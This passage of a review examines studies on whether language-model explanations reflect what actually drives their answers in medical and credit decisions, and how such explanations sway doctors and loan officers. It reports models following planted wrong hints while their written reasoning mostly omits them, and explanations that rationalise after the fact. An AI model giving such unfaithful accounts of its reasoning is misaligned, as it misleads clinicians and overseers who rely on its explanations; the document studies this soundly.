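The correlation between the last two columns is 0.54. The explanations get the kidney result right, but they usually omit the second drug, which matters quite a lot, and often cite age, which hardly matters. If they cited the second drug 60% of the time and age 10% of the time, the correlation would be 0.97.

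A correlation over three or four concepts is very unstable, so Matton and colleagues fit a statistical model to all the questions together instead of calculating each question's score separately. They assume that concepts of the same type, such as symptoms, have effects of similar size throughout a dataset. This also prevents the formula from giving an infinite effect when an answer that never came up in the original 50 runs appears after the change.

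They applied the test to 30 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They only removed concepts from these questions, because the consequences of changing a clinical value can be hard to judge. Their example is a heart that pumps out 35% of its blood per beat instead of 30%.

The scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5 (with a 90% interval from 0.18 to 0.77), 0.34 for GPT-4o (0.05 to 0.65) and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.01 to 0.59). The intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little, and all three models are now old. The results do indicate that the explanations were related to what influenced the answers, but not closely enough for a doctor to rely on one.

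One question shows what a low score can look like. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice with low blood pressure and a slow pulse. At the hospital she is alert and oriented and "noted to be anorexic", insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The model has to pick the best long-term treatment from cognitive behavioural therapy, in-patient psychiatric care, antidepressants and appetite stimulants. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

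| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

Mental status had the largest effect of any concept in the question, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. A doctor who read them would reasonably conclude that the blood pressure and the refusal had determined the answer.

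It is hard to call this a clear omission without seeing the rewritten question. "Alert and oriented" is in the same sentence as "noted to be anorexic", and if GPT-4o removed or softened both, Claude may have been reacting to the loss of the diagnosis. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. A hospital running this test should have a clinician read the edited cases, at least those with the most surprising results.

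### Redacting the evidence a step relies on

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 MedQA questions. Each model had to answer in at most five steps and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. Afolabi and colleagues then replaced the quoted words in the question with "[REDACTED]", one quotation at a time, and asked again.

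Only about 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the steps were often rationalisations after the fact.

One of their own examples suggests a more innocent explanation. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin with silver hair, and white blood cells containing large bubbles full of microbes. The model cites all three findings and diagnoses Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. When the researchers redact "recurrent bacterial infections", no information is lost, because the next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections". Without either mention, the hair and blood cells would probably still be enough for the diagnosis. A good doctor would give the same diagnosis and could honestly cite all three findings.

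Like occlusion, this test can't distinguish redundant evidence from evidence that the model ignored, so removing all three findings at once would help. If the model still answered "Chediak-Higashi" without them, it would have to be guessing from the options or reproducing a memorised answer, which is possible because MedQA has been public for years.

Removals made the models less accurate overall, so Afolabi and colleagues' report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them is misleading. GPT-5 began with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Removals turned an average of 5% of the right answers wrong and 31% of the wrong answers right, so GPT-5 lost 4.6 right answers and gained 2.5 on average. The same arithmetic gives a net loss for the other two models. (Claude's accuracy falls by one percentage point in the article's main text and by eight in its appendix, and only the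 second figure fits the arithmetic.) The 31% is also very imprecise because GPT-5 began with so few wrong answers.

### Wrong hints in medical questions

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. When the hint was right, the models chose the hinted answer in 99% to 100% of cases. These are the results for wrong hints:

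| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed wrong hints 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned them. It never mentioned a correct hint, perhaps because the medical evidence already pointed to the same option and there was no conflict to explain.

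The zeros should be read with caution. A program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "based on the hint" or "the hint suggests", so it would have counted a model that wrote "the question indicates B" as not mentioning the hint. Afolabi and colleagues compared the program's results with their own reading of a sample and found no disagreements, but they acknowledge that it could miss subtler wording. There was also little space for reasoning.

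These results seem to conflict with the report by Mayne, Kang and colleagues that Claude Opus 4, a slightly earlier model, had learned to ignore the usual hints. But the hint here was unusually blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat a user's statement of the correct answer as part of the task. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often models are misled in practice, but still a fair test of whether they disclose the hint's influence.

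In a hospital, the same kind of influence would come from a referral letter that says "probable migraine". A model can reasonably give weight to the referring doctor's opinion, but the danger is that it repeats "migraine" with reasons drawn only from the symptoms. The model's answer then looks like independent confirmation, and the second doctor counts the same opinion twice.

Less obvious cues had little effect. Afolabi and colleagues gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, then a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. The earlier finding by Turpin and colleagues that such patterns sway models therefore didn't carry over to these models and questions.

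### When the evidence is a scan

Some models read images as well as text, so their rationales can mislead in another way. A model might describe a scan convincingly but base its decision on something else.

Jang, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *A Rationale-Conditioned Image-Contrast Audit of OCT Dependence in Vision-Language Models*, looked for this in models that predict whether a patient will continue or stop a course of eye injections. Each model saw a cross-sectional scan of the retina and wrote a rationale. The researchers then kept the rationale fixed and measured the probability of "continue" with the real scan and with a plain grey image in its place. If the scan adds information that the rationale lacks, the difference between the two probabilities should help to separate the patients who continued from those who stopped.

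Of 22 combinations of model and training method, 21 gave results compatible with guessing, and the other gave a result in the wrong direction. Yet some models could identify features in the scans quite well, and a simple formula using five facts, such as age and current eyesight, predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.73.

Jang and colleagues explain why this test can't show that the models ignored the scans. A model may use the scan while writing the rationale and then base its decision on the text alone. Replacing the scan just before the decision would then make no difference, even though the decision depended on it. To measure the total effect, researchers would need to have the model write a new rationale for the replacement image. Another patient's scan would also be a better replacement than a grey rectangle, which is unlike the model's normal input. The main test included only 69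 eyes, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

### Counterfactual patients

A doctor could learn from a checked counterfactual, for example, that the model would not have suggested the lower dose if the kidney result had been normal. If a new kidney result arrives in the afternoon, the doctor knows that the morning's suggestion may be out of date.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested whether models can write such counterfactuals themselves. Six models answered 150 MedQA questions. After each answer, the researchers picked a different option and asked the model to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then answered the rewritten question. A counterfactual counted as valid if the model switched to the chosen option and the edit to the case was plausible and small.

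Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. One valid attempt started from a question about a 50 kg man who needs a first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Using the numbers in the question, the dose is 60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units. Google's medical model MedGemma 27B changed his weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose to 3,000 units. The change is small and easy to check, and it alters the answer for the right reason.

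More than half of the failures (385 of 672) were edits that did not change the answer. In one case, a young man's symptoms pointed to Crohn's disease, and GPT-4o mini changed him into a young woman, which left the diagnosis the same. Another 175 edits changed too much, and 104 gave the new answer without changing the underlying facts.

The 25% figure probably understates what the models can do, because the researchers always took the first option that differed from the model's answer. Some of those options belong to a different disease, and no small change would make them correct. The figure may also be too high, because only language models (mostly GPT-4o mini) judged plausibility, and no clinician checked their judgements. They labelled none of the 900 attempts implausible, which is hard to believe for any method of generating fictional patients.

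Changing a single finding can easily produce a patient who couldn't exist. Suppose the notes describe someone with kidney failure who has dialysis three times a week, and a program changes the kidney result to normal. The notes are now contradictory, because someone with normal kidneys wouldn't need regular dialysis. If the model withdraws its suggestion, the cause may be the kidney result or the contradiction. The heparin example works only because the question is so short. In a full record, the patient's body mass index and the doses of his other drugs would have to change with his weight.

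Changing all the linked findings at once gives a believable patient, but the test can't show which of them mattered. That is often acceptable to a doctor, since "if the kidneys had been healthy" is a more natural condition than "if this one number had been different". It isn't enough for a validator who wants to know whether the model uses the kidney result or just the word "dialysis". Comparing real patients who differ in only a few respects avoids contradictory findings, although close matches may be hard to find for anyone with an unusual illness.

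### Changing only the patient's description

In a second test, Purkayastha and colleagues put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of each question, using six versions that combined male or female with white, Black or Hispanic. Some of the resulting patients were impossible. The researchers compared the answers with the answer to the original question and found that they differed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

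This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because the added words often clashed with the case. For example, one version of a question about a 25-year-old woman with double vision opened by calling the patient a 45-year-old white man. MedGemma changed its answer for four of the six versions of that question, but we can't tell whether it was responding to race, sex, age or the contradiction.

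The study also lacks a control for answers that change by chance, which matters because the models sampled their answers. A companion study by the same three researchers, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), allows a rough estimate of how often this happens. It put 150 MedQA questions to the same six models ten times each and measured how consistent the answers were.

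| Model | Valid counterfactuals | Answers changed by added description | Consistency over ten repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 63.3% | 16.0% | 96% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 25.3% | 31.3% | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.7% | 30.7% | 92% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 18.0% | 59.3% | 73% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 10.7% | 48.7% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 10.0% | 30.0% | 92% |

If consistency means the share of runs that gave the most common answer, two runs of an unchanged question would give different answers about 4% to 8% of the time for MedGemma and 27% to 45% of the time for OpenBioLLM, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across questions. Chance could then account for a quarter to a half of MedGemma's changes and perhaps three quarters of OpenBioLLM's. The figures in the third column average 36%, not 20.3%, although every model had the same number of comparisons, so at least one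 of the two must have been counted differently.

Some of the remaining changes may well be due to race or sex. To find out, a hospital could edit the description already in the notes instead of adding a new one, leave out cases where sex or ancestry is medically relevant, and run each version enough times to measure how much the answers vary when the text stays the same.

### Whether correct answers have less faithful explanations

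Bolla and colleagues claim that explanations tend to be less faithful when the answer is correct. Each model named five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers deleted these concepts from the question one at a time and counted a concept as causal if the answer changed. On average, 23.3% of the named concepts counted as causal. The faithfulness score was 0.212 for questions the model answered correctly and 0.398 for those it got wrong.

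If this were right, a doctor would have more reason to distrust the explanation of a sound suggestion than of an unsound one. But the score attributes every changed answer to the deletion, without comparing how often answers change when the same question is repeated. The six models' average consistency was about 88%, so if the researchers used the same sampling settings for both tests, repeating the question would have changed at least 12% of the answers, about half of the 23.3%.

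Chance changes are also more common where the model is unsure, and it is usually less sure of its wrong answers. Suppose repeating the question changes 35% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. Subtracting these invented rates from the scores leaves about 5 percentage points for the wrong answers and 16 for the correct ones, which reverses the claim. Bolla and colleagues also found that the more consistent a model's answers were, the lower the score (a correlation of −0.47). They read this as a warning that a consistent model may be relying on a shortcut, but the same pattern would be expected if the score partly measured inconsistency.

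Redundant evidence has a similar effect. Easy questions, which models mostly get right, tend to contain several clues to the answer, so deleting one changes little.

The study's worked example raises a further doubt. It describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini names five concepts, including "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", and the example counts both as causal. The model inferred both from the case description, and neither appears in it as printed. If there was nothing to delete, the question stayed the same and the answer probably changed by chance.

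Bolla and colleagues also report that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they named, and conclude that agreement between models can hide different reasoning. That may be true, but when a single model answered the same question twice, its two answers shared only 3% to 13% of the concepts named. The measure is therefore probably picking up differences in wording, such as "cardiac anomalies" in one run and "overriding great vessel" in the next.

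## How explanations change the decisions of the people who read them

A doctor or loan officer who reads an explanation still has to decide whether to follow the model's output. Ideally, the explanation makes them more likely to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Following a wrong output is over-reliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an experiment with loan applications, measures it as the share of cases in which people follow an incorrect recommendation. Sun also counts inappropriately handing a decision to the system as over-reliance, and notes that people may do this to avoid responsibility, so a loan officer who follows whatever the model suggests may not believe it.

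### Better decisions can hide more over-reliance

Suppose a model correctly assesses 80 of 100 loan applications. Without explanations, a loan officer follows 60 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one produces the right decision, so the officer gets 60 + 12 = 72 right. With fluent explanations, the officer follows 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones, and gets 76 + 6 = 82 right. Accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but over-reliance, the share of wrong answers the officer follows, rises from 40% to 70%.

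If p is the share of the model's answers that are right, then

change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance of right answers) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

With a model that is right 80% of the time, the explanations raise the officer's accuracy by 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. With a model that is right half the time, the same explanations would lower it by five points. An explanation format that improves decisions with one model can therefore worsen them with a less accurate one, even if readers respond to it in the same way.

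People can also agree with a wrong output without having been misled by it. In a trial of software for reading lung tissue samples, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' final diagnoses matched a wrong prediction in 93 of 120 cases. In 81 of those, the pathologist had already been wrong without the software, and in the other 12 the pathologist had changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

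### Radiologists with three kinds of advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from options. One group had no advice. The other three saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4, with its mistakes left in. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

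| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (24 more had no advice) | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Advice correct | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy over no advice, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 95% interval for the gain | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
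| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The step-by-step group also beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2). The single-diagnosis advice sometimes included a brief reason and averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step advice.

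Part of the 7.2 points probably comes from better advice, because the step-by-step version was right about one more patient in 20. If radiologists follow correct advice about 90% of the time, that extra patient could add at most 4.5 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tested in two ways whether step-by-step explanations still helped after accounting for whether the advice was right, and got different results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high in the step-by-step group as in the single-diagnosis group. But when they kept only the patients for whom every format was equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage. Accuracy on those patients was 77.6% with no advice, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with a list of diagnoses and 94.0% with step-by-step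 reasoning. These percentages would fit a subset of only eight patients, and scores so close to 100% leave little room for one format to beat another. The second check therefore doesn't refute the effect, but leaves its size very uncertain.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps doctors notice the model's errors. That seems to hold when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis, because the step-by-step and single-diagnosis groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often. The step-by-step group mainly did better at accepting right diagnoses, including those with faulty explanations, which it followed 94.0% of the time. Bad reasoning apparently didn't lead these radiologists to reject a diagnosis. The rates are rough, since GPT-4 was wrong about only four to seven patients in each format, and not always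 the same ones.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list did so badly because five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. If they are right, the result is awkward for hospitals, because listing alternatives is normal medical practice and seems like the more cautious format.

The experiment didn't measure faithfulness. Nobody removed a finding from a case to see whether GPT-4's diagnosis depended on it, so every step could have been a rationalisation. The results are evidence only that step-by-step text can be useful to radiologists.

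### What clinicians say they prefer

The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, but their results differed by format. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask clinicians which explanations they value.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation with 39 nurses and physicians at two US academic health systems. The explanations were for a conventional risk model, a neural network trained on hospital measurements, which estimated the chance that a ward patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. It produced no text. For each of five synthetic patients, the clinicians saw attribution scores, a counterfactual (which readings would have to differ for the patient to drop out of the top 5% of risk) and a rule (a set of conditions that is enough to keep the patient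 in the top 5%).

The first three rows of the table are average agreement on a scale from −2 to +2.

| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the clinician's own list of the five most important features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

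Brown and colleagues recommend making attribution the main type of explanation, but the differences are small, and most were no longer significant when the clinicians gave each type an overall rating at the end. Attribution also had an advantage in the last row because its displays showed more features, which gives people more reasons to revise a list of five. The attribution displays showed five to seven features, including every feature in the other two explanations, while the counterfactuals and rules averaged fewer than four.

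A larger problem for our question is that the study included no wrong predictions, so it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. The model classified all five patients as high-risk, and a clinician had confirmed beforehand that they looked high-risk. The study does give some idea of what clinicians will accept on a screen. Eighteen of the 39 wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 30 preferred a short list of attributions to a full one. The clinicians also found counterfactuals fairly easy to understand, although a survey that took 48 minutes on average is a poor test of the earlier warning about using them in intensive care.

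### Fluent advice that is wrong

In several studies, researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. Some received error-free suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious errors inserted. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the model.

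This doesn't show that fluent explanations caused the harm, because both groups received fluent text. A suggestion without an explanation can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while being shown a category that supposedly came from an AI system. When the category was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review calls it plausible that confident prose increases such deference, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

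Older work suggests that explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations from a language model made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

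In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions on their own. They then saw a language model's answer to each question with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

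Chanda and colleagues separate the two kinds of reliance by looking only at cases where the physician and the model disagreed in a way that mattered:

| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

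Trusting the passages was sensible on average. When most of the physicians who checked a question found at least one supportive passage, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But that trust could seriously mislead physicians when the model was wrong. A passage can discuss the right disease without establishing the answer, and physicians often missed this.

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and nobody randomly assigned good or bad passages. Physicians judged the passages after seeing the model's answer, so the answer may have persuaded some of them to judge the passages more favourably. The study had no group without passages or without the model, so some of the overall gain may come from answering a second time.

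*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Visible inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced over-reliance. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the dermatology results, because the 2025 study compares answers with and without sources, while the dermatology results compare passages that seemed supportive with passages that didn't. Sources may reduce over-reliance overall and still mislead readers when a wrong answer comes with a convincing source.

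### Applicants who see the exact rule

The largest experiment on credit decisions covered here comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge five algorithmic decisions. The algorithm was a simple decision tree, so the explanations could describe exactly how it worked.

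The comparison group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants. A second group saw only the features the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction. A third saw a combination of the two, and a fourth saw that combination plus the exact rule. The first column of figures shows the comparison group's results, and the others show differences from those results in percentage points.

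| | All available data | Features considered | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted a correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged a refusal that relied on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored relevant features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
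| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Explaining how the algorithm worked helped people slightly with the one error they could check against the applicant's profile, but it also made them more confident and worse at noticing bad logic. In the fourth scenario, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of debt collection accounts and ignored everything else. About 77% of people challenged this decision after seeing the data, but only about 59% did when they also saw the rule.

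Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Extra text may make errors harder to find, or a stated rule may lead people to check whether the lender followed it instead of whether it makes sense. The second seems more likely to explain the effect of adding the rule. Adding it to the combination lowered detection by 12 points in the fourth scenario but by only about 2 when the data were wrong, whereas longer text should have made both errors harder to spot.

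The participants were members of the public judging invented cases. A loan officer who knows the bank's policy might be better at questioning a rule, and some lenders might defend the refusal in the fourth scenario. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment didn't test whether explaining a decision is better than giving no explanation.

### When an unfaithful explanation helps, and when it does harm

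The experiment with the exact rule shows that a faithful explanation can leave people worse at rejecting wrong decisions. An unfaithful explanation can also help people judge a decision. Suppose GPT-4 recognises a disease from the overall look of a scan, but explains the diagnosis by saying there is a mass in the left lung. The explanation is unfaithful, but a radiologist can check for the mass. If it is there and points to the diagnosis, the explanation has helped, and if the lung is clear, the radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

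This works because the radiologist can check the claim against the patient and knows what follows from it. That may be enough for a decision about today's patient. But the diagnosis can be wrong even when every claim is true, if the model leaves out the findings against it, so the radiologist also has to look for what the text doesn't mention. Checking also takes time and skill. The dermatology physicians had the passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and still abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

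An unfaithful explanation does more harm when readers use it to predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model keeps suggesting lower doses and citing poor kidney function, but the actual trigger is a second drug that those patients also take. Each explanation passes the doctor's check because the kidney results really are poor. After a few months, the doctor reasonably believes that the model will flag any patient with poor kidney function. Then a patient arrives with equally poor kidney function but isn't taking the second drug. The model suggests no change, so the doctor has no explanation to check and assumes the dose is fine.

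A rejected applicant whose letter cites only debt is in a similar position, as is a validator who relies on such explanations when approving the model for a new group of customers. The prediction tests described earlier come closest to measuring this kind of usefulness, but they used language models instead of human readers.

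## Choosing an explanation, checking it before use and recording it

The hospital in the last example could have protected the doctor by testing the model's explanations before anyone relied on them. It would first have had to choose a kind of explanation and decide how often it could tolerate being wrong. A few studies help with choosing the kind of explanation because they test different kinds in the same way.

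### Direct comparisons

One such test hides the words that each method ranks highest and counts how often the model changes its answer. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) ran it on three open-weight models that are now old. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, checked claims against evidence, and identified people's medical occupations from short biographies. The researchers asked each model to list the important words, and ranked the words by attention and by gradient.

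The test was useless at first on the sentence pairs because the models were close to guessing, and Mistral and Llama 2 never changed an answer even when the researchers hid the whole text. A bank should try hiding the whole input from its own model before any deletion test, because a model that answers "decline" to a blank application will make every explanation look unfaithful.

Fayyaz and colleagues then trained the models further on each task and repeated the test. These are the shares of answers on the sentence pairs that changed:

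| Words hidden | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by the model | 33% | 22% | 16% |
| Highest attention | 31% | 30% | 44% |
| Highest gradient | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Random | 27% | 28% | 27% |
| Marked by people | 50% | 51% | 50% |

Gradients clearly did best of the three methods. Attention barely beat random words for two of the models. The words that Llama 3 and Mistral listed did worse than random ones, partly because the models sometimes listed too few words or words that weren't in the text, so there were fewer words to hide.

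The ranking also doesn't always hold. Before its extra training, Llama 3 could already identify the occupations quite well, and hiding the words it listed changed 37% of its answers. Hiding the words selected by attention and gradients changed 22% to 29%.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, judged the models' own lists more favourably. They tested four open-weight models on film reviews and on news articles about forced labour, and asked for the important words only when the model's answer was right. They also computed scores by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the network to the input tokens.

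Cohen's κ measures agreement with human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On English film reviews, κ was between 0.53 and 0.60 for the lists from three of the models and between 0.32 and 0.35 for the fourth. For LRP it was mostly close to zero. But hiding the words lowered the probability of the model's answer by roughly similar amounts whichever method had picked them, so low plausibility was not a good reason to reject LRP.

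LRP's highest scores typically fell on the instructions in the prompt, such as the question or the definition of a category. In lending, the equivalent would be telling an applicant that the words "approve or decline" mattered most. So the bank should decide in advance which parts of the prompt the scores may cover.

The two studies used different attribution methods, and only Fayyaz and colleagues included wrong answers. Neither gives a ranking that a bank could safely apply to a newer model.

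In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used the prediction test to compare explanations on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini was given a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The attribution scores came from changing parts of the passage and recording the effect. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, averaged across three open-weight models.

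| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 21.5 |
| Quotation of the highest-scoring sentence | 13.8 |
| That sentence and its highest-scoring words | 8.6 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Scored evidence rewritten as one fluent sentence | 2.1 |
| Quotation of the highest-scoring word | −0.3 |

The chain of thought's lead probably owes a lot to the information it gives about the passage. When Hong and Roth used Llama 3's chains of thought to predict the other two models' answers, the gain was 18.2 points, only slightly less than the 20.3 points from those models' own chains. In one example, the chain of thought points out that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which is what the second question asks about. An explanation of one loan refusal won't give a loan officer the answer to the next application.

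Among the other formats, a quoted sentence helped about four times as much as a rationale written after the answer, and a single word didn't help. A single-word highlight, such as "missed" or "recent", is therefore a poor explanation even if the score behind it is right.

### Using one method to guide another

One way to combine methods is to compute attribution scores and have a language model write the explanation from them. Hong and Roth tried this by giving GPT-4o mini the highest-scoring evidence and telling it to add nothing. As the table shows, the result was easier to read but gained only 2.1 points. The concise sentence may have dropped details that the predictor needed. A bank that writes letters this way should probably quote the applicant's own words, such as "started new job in March", and let the language model write only the text around them.

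The model's own explanation can also guide the tests. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, used this approach on models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. Banks have to make the same decision, for example when a missed payment may belong to another customer with a similar name.

One of the methods they tested, CERTA, finds a real record that gets the opposite answer and copies its values into the original record until the model's answer changes. In lending, the bank would copy facts from an approved application into the refused one, alone and in combination, and would repeat this with other approved applications. The score for debt payments would then be the share of the changes that reversed the model's answer in which debt payments were included.

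Trying every combination is expensive. Twenty facts have over a million combinations, while ten have 1,023. The method that Teofili and colleagues propose, Ellmer, cuts the list down first:

1. Ask the model to score the facts, using three different prompts.
2. Keep the facts that come up most often among the top scores.
3. If those facts hold too small a share of the total score, add more.
4. Run the search on the remaining facts only.

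Teofili and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten sets of records. They removed the highest-scoring fields step by step and measured the remaining accuracy, so a lower number means more faithful scores. The averages were 0.15 to 0.32 for scores the models wrote themselves, 0.03 or 0.04 for CERTA, and 0.03 to 0.06 for Ellmer with CERTA.

On average, 62% to 78% of the counterfactuals that the models wrote by changing individual words were valid. CERTA and Ellmer with CERTA scored 100%, but that is because the search continues until the answer changes. According to the results section, Ellmer used a tenth to a hundredth as many tokens as a full search, although the saving given in the abstract is only up to tenfold. Some blocks of figures appear twice under different models or settings, presumably by mistake, so I wouldn't rely on the second decimal place.

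The models' own scores depended on the prompt. Kendall's τ between the rankings from two different prompts averaged 0.61 to 0.66 for GPT-5 and 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. This is a good reason to ask several times, as Ellmer does.

This shortcut is risky because the search never tests a fact that is missing from the model's output. If the job note doesn't appear in the output under any of the three prompts, the bank may find a valid counterfactual about debt and stop searching. To prevent this, the bank can add its own list of facts that the search must include, such as free-text notes and anything that might stand in for a protected characteristic.

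### The three methods side by side

The costs below are for one decision and assume that the bank already has the model running.

| | Attention map | Counterfactual explanation | Generated rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Full weights | Black-box access; token probabilities make it much cheaper | Black-box access |
| Cost in model calls | One, with software that keeps the weights | One per edit with token probabilities; otherwise tens to thousands per edit | None if it comes with the answer, one if the bank asks afterwards; testing it costs as much as a set of counterfactuals |
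| Claim it can support | These positions drew on each other in these heads and layers | With this change and everything else the same, the model gives the other answer | The model offered these reasons |
| Typical failure | Dark shading on a word that made no difference | True but misleading, because it omits another cause or describes an unrealistic person | Sensible reasons that omit or misstate the cause |
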